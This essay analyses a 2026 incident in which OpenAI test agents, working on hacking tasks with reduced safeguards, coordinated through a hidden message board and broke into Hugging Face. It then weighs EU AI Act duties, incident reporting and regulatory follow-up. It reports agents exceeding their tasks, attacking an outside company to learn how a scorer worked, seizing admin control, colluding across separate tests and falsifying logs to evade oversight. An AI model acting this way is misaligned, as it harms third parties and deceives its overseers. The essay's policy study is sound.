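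OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Two models took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product running with reduced safeguards.

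The outside investigators were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe tests involving tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories.

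Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had found the right answer by a shortcut, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to reject it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check for shortcuts, so they gained nothing from the attack.

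OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to the cyber tests | On-call staff advised that the tests did not have to stop |
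| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | It took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it had not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | It asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
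| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents and to the link with Hugging Face | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

For days nobody was directing the agents, but OpenAI could still shut them down once it knew what they were doing. It stopped the tests on 20 July and all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Under the Code's definition, this was therefore at most a partial loss of control.

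The agents' aim, a passing score, was also narrower than escape. METR found that some joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair because similar behaviour with a more harmful target, or with records that were harder to reconstruct, would have been much worse.

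### Other incidents that summer

The OpenAI case apparently prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the company reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points and did not discover any new flaws. The human error was greater than at OpenAI, but the models still attacked real organisations.

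Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists access to a portal of Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. The total does not show how common such behaviour is, because it depends on what companies notice and disclose, and nobody has published the number of runs without incident.

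### The seven requirements and the July attack

In substance, the July tests fell short of most of the seven requirements. The agents did not behave as expected and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, which is a failure of technical robustness and safety. They copied private data. They also falsified records, which made their actions harder to trace. Responsibility inside OpenAI was unclear in practice, since the people who saw the first signs in May and the people who dealt with the July outage did not have the same information.

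Human oversight failed most clearly. No engineer approved the agents' actions, and probably no one could have followed them as they happened. METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading of about 1,300 transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The human-in-command approach would have worked better because it requires managers to decide whether to run a system at all. A manager who took that question seriously after the alert on 27 June would probably have paused the tests.

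Nobody was required to check any of this. The 2019 guidelines are voluntary, and their checklist is mainly for teams preparing a system for users. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so its staff would not have reached the stage of using the checklist. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would not have helped either, because they do not apply yet and a hacking test is not one of the sensitive uses they cover.

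The HLEG asked for proactive safety work where development itself may be very risky. A team that removes a model's safeguards to test how well it can hack should recognise that this applies to its work. It would then have looked for a secure place to run the test, which OpenAI thought it already had. Because the list focuses on outside attackers, people using it would have been less likely to ask whether agents in separate tests might work together, or alter the records that people use to supervise them.

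### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers therefore argue that the Act did not cover the July tests. But Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

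The official's reading has some appeal, since it would be strange if the rules on loss of control did not cover a company because it lost control of its model early. But if the Act applies only once a model has escaped, the developer had no duty under it to prevent the escape. The exception for real-world testing does not solve this problem, because it seems to cover trials that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside.

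The argument is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sold this model, and if it did so in the Union, Article 55 already applied to the model. The exclusion covers testing before a model is placed on the market, so it seems unlikely to cover later tests. OpenAI could reply that the version it tested had different safeguards from the one it sells, but that reply is weak because Article 55 concerns the model, and the safeguards OpenAI removed were partly software around the model.

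OpenAI has a better case with the research model, which caused most of the damage. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model". A week later, the company added that the model was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. The correction may matter legally because a signatory of the Code must complete a full assessment of a model before release, and it can argue that this duty never arises for a model it will not release.

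The Commission could answer that the two models are legally one. Its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as part of a single model's lifecycle. OpenAI has disclosed that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether both came from the same run. If they did, the research model's development would belong to the lifecycle of a model on the market, and Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from development. Otherwise, the Commission would have to rely on the official's argument about effects, or show that OpenAI's internal use of the model counts as placing it on the market under the guidelines. The latter would be difficult because only a small number of researchers used the model, and only for research.

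Running the models as agents makes no legal difference. The European Commission has explained that the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to agents, which are not a separate category.

Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. A fine for something OpenAI did or failed to do in July would probably be challenged in court.

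### Models withheld from the EU

A company can also withhold a finished model from European customers. This problem arose in the spring with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which took over simulated networks in AISI's tests. Members of the European Parliament called the EU's rules inadequate for such models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, replied that from 2 August the Commission would be able to request information and access to models for evaluation.

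These powers apply to providers of models on the Union market, and it is unclear whether Mythos Preview was on that market. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported in June that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. On one reading, offering a model to selected European organisations places it on the market, since the Act does not require a provider to sell to everybody. On another, letting a public agency examine a model for security purposes does not place it on the market, because this is not a commercial activity. The second reading is more convincing if Anthropic had no other European users.

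Availability can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to European law. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with an American national security order. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, responded that Europe was "not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

A model that is not sold in Europe can still harm Europeans. An attacker elsewhere could use it against a European hospital, and agents that escape from a test in California can reach a server in Paris. The Act ties the developer's duties to where it sells the model, which works better for faulty products than for loss of control over a model. The HLEG's list would have done no better because it was not legally binding, but its wording did not depend on a model being sold.

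### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
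- an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Nobody died, and the company contained the intrusion. A lawyer could argue that copying private code is serious harm to property, or that access to private data infringed data protection rights, but both arguments depend on details that the companies have not published.

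The Code is clearer because it also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, so under the five-day rule it had until 25 July.

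OpenAI seems to have met that deadline. It went public on 21 July. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Hennis (2026) doubts it in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, written for a training company. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The involvement of a commercial model supports their conclusion, because OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that Article 55 did not apply if only the research model had taken part.

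On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach in the Code's sense, the company had to report it by 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI could argue that the breach affected only its own systems and that it had repaired them. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the breach. A report would not necessarily have stopped the attack, since the AI Office had no enforcement powers yet and would have had one day to react. But to write it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to explain what the agents had been doing, which might have alerted the people in charge to the observations from May.

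Outside the systemic-risk rules, the HLEG's accountability requirement includes reporting negative impacts, and Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one purpose of this duty as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. The same reasoning applies to models under test, but Article 73 does not cover them.

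Companies may hesitate to report an incident when they are unsure whether they have to. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier with a template for incidents involving systemic-risk models, and it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### The AI Office since August 2026

*EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026) cites a 25 August interview in which Virkkunen called the loss of human control over AI one of the most serious security risks. The AI Office had probably begun sending its first requests for information by then. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and Mondaq gives a later date, but Mätzler's is more plausible because Borak reported the requests on 26 August.

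In October Virkkunen said that the questions about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and those about copyright and training data to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The figure of more than 30, which Mondaq gave for the second group alone, therefore looks like the total. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), citing an interview with Euractiv, reports that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

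Constantin writes that one safety question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is the right question to ask after July. The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, the companies had voluntarily provided documents that the AI Office considered insufficient. "Investigating" is a little strong, because a request for information is a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026). By mid-October the Commission had not announced that either company had broken the Act, and it had imposed no sanction.

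The Commission's scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents of loss of control, where it also discussed whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*, last updated on 5 November, mentions no formal alert. The Act has at least created a body that can regularly assess longer-term concerns, as the HLEG asked in 2019. The panel's 60 members include Herbosch and Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators, so it has first-hand knowledge of the July case.

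People outside the Commission have limited ways to start a case. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on another company's model, but its general complaints tool does not cover Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company attacked by an escaped agent can therefore complain formally about a breach of Article 55 only if it also builds on the model behind the agent, though it can still write to the AI Office or sue.

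The office also has few people for this work. In June about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, while the chairs of the Code had called for 100 in the safety unit. Forty people can read ten companies' answers, but checking those answers by testing the models would take much more work.

### What the loss-of-control category changed

The category did not prevent the attack, even though OpenAI had signed the Code and so committed to assessing this risk. The test that went wrong was of a kind the Code calls for, since evaluators need a version of a model with as few safeguards as possible. OpenAI would probably have run it without the Code, because it uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. But a framework that requires companies to bring out dangerous abilities also needs strict rules on where they do so, including for models they will never sell.

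There is also no sign that the category helped anyone detect the agents. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems, and OpenAI found its agents through ordinary security monitoring. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it uses for its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but that monitoring was not running during the tests. The Code's treatment of near misses does contain the right idea. The events of May and June were a reason to reconsider whether the research model was safe to run, even though nobody outside OpenAI appeared to have suffered serious harm by then, but OpenAI's staff mostly treated them as a fault to repair.

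The case that the category made a difference is strongest for reporting. Two companies told a European regulator about incidents in their internal tests before they told the public, and neither the 2019 list nor the high-risk rules gave them any reason to do so. They might have told the regulator without the Act, because both published the incidents anyway and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. The follow-up is easier to attribute to the Act, because the AI Office could demand more when it was dissatisfied with the voluntary documents, and a false answer can lead to a fine.

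If the category led a company to improve a test environment in time, no incident occurred and outsiders probably never heard about it. The public record therefore shows more of the rules' failures than their successes. The record of failures is also incomplete. OpenAI's framework and model reports are public only in summary, if at all, so outsiders cannot see how the company had assessed the research model, or whether it had done so under the Code.

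METR's investigation fills only part of this gap. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI was forthcoming. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, though they stand by their conclusions. Their remit did not cover the training incidents in May or OpenAI's handling of the warnings. The AI Office can request records of both if Article 55 covers the models involved, but it has not said whether it has done so.
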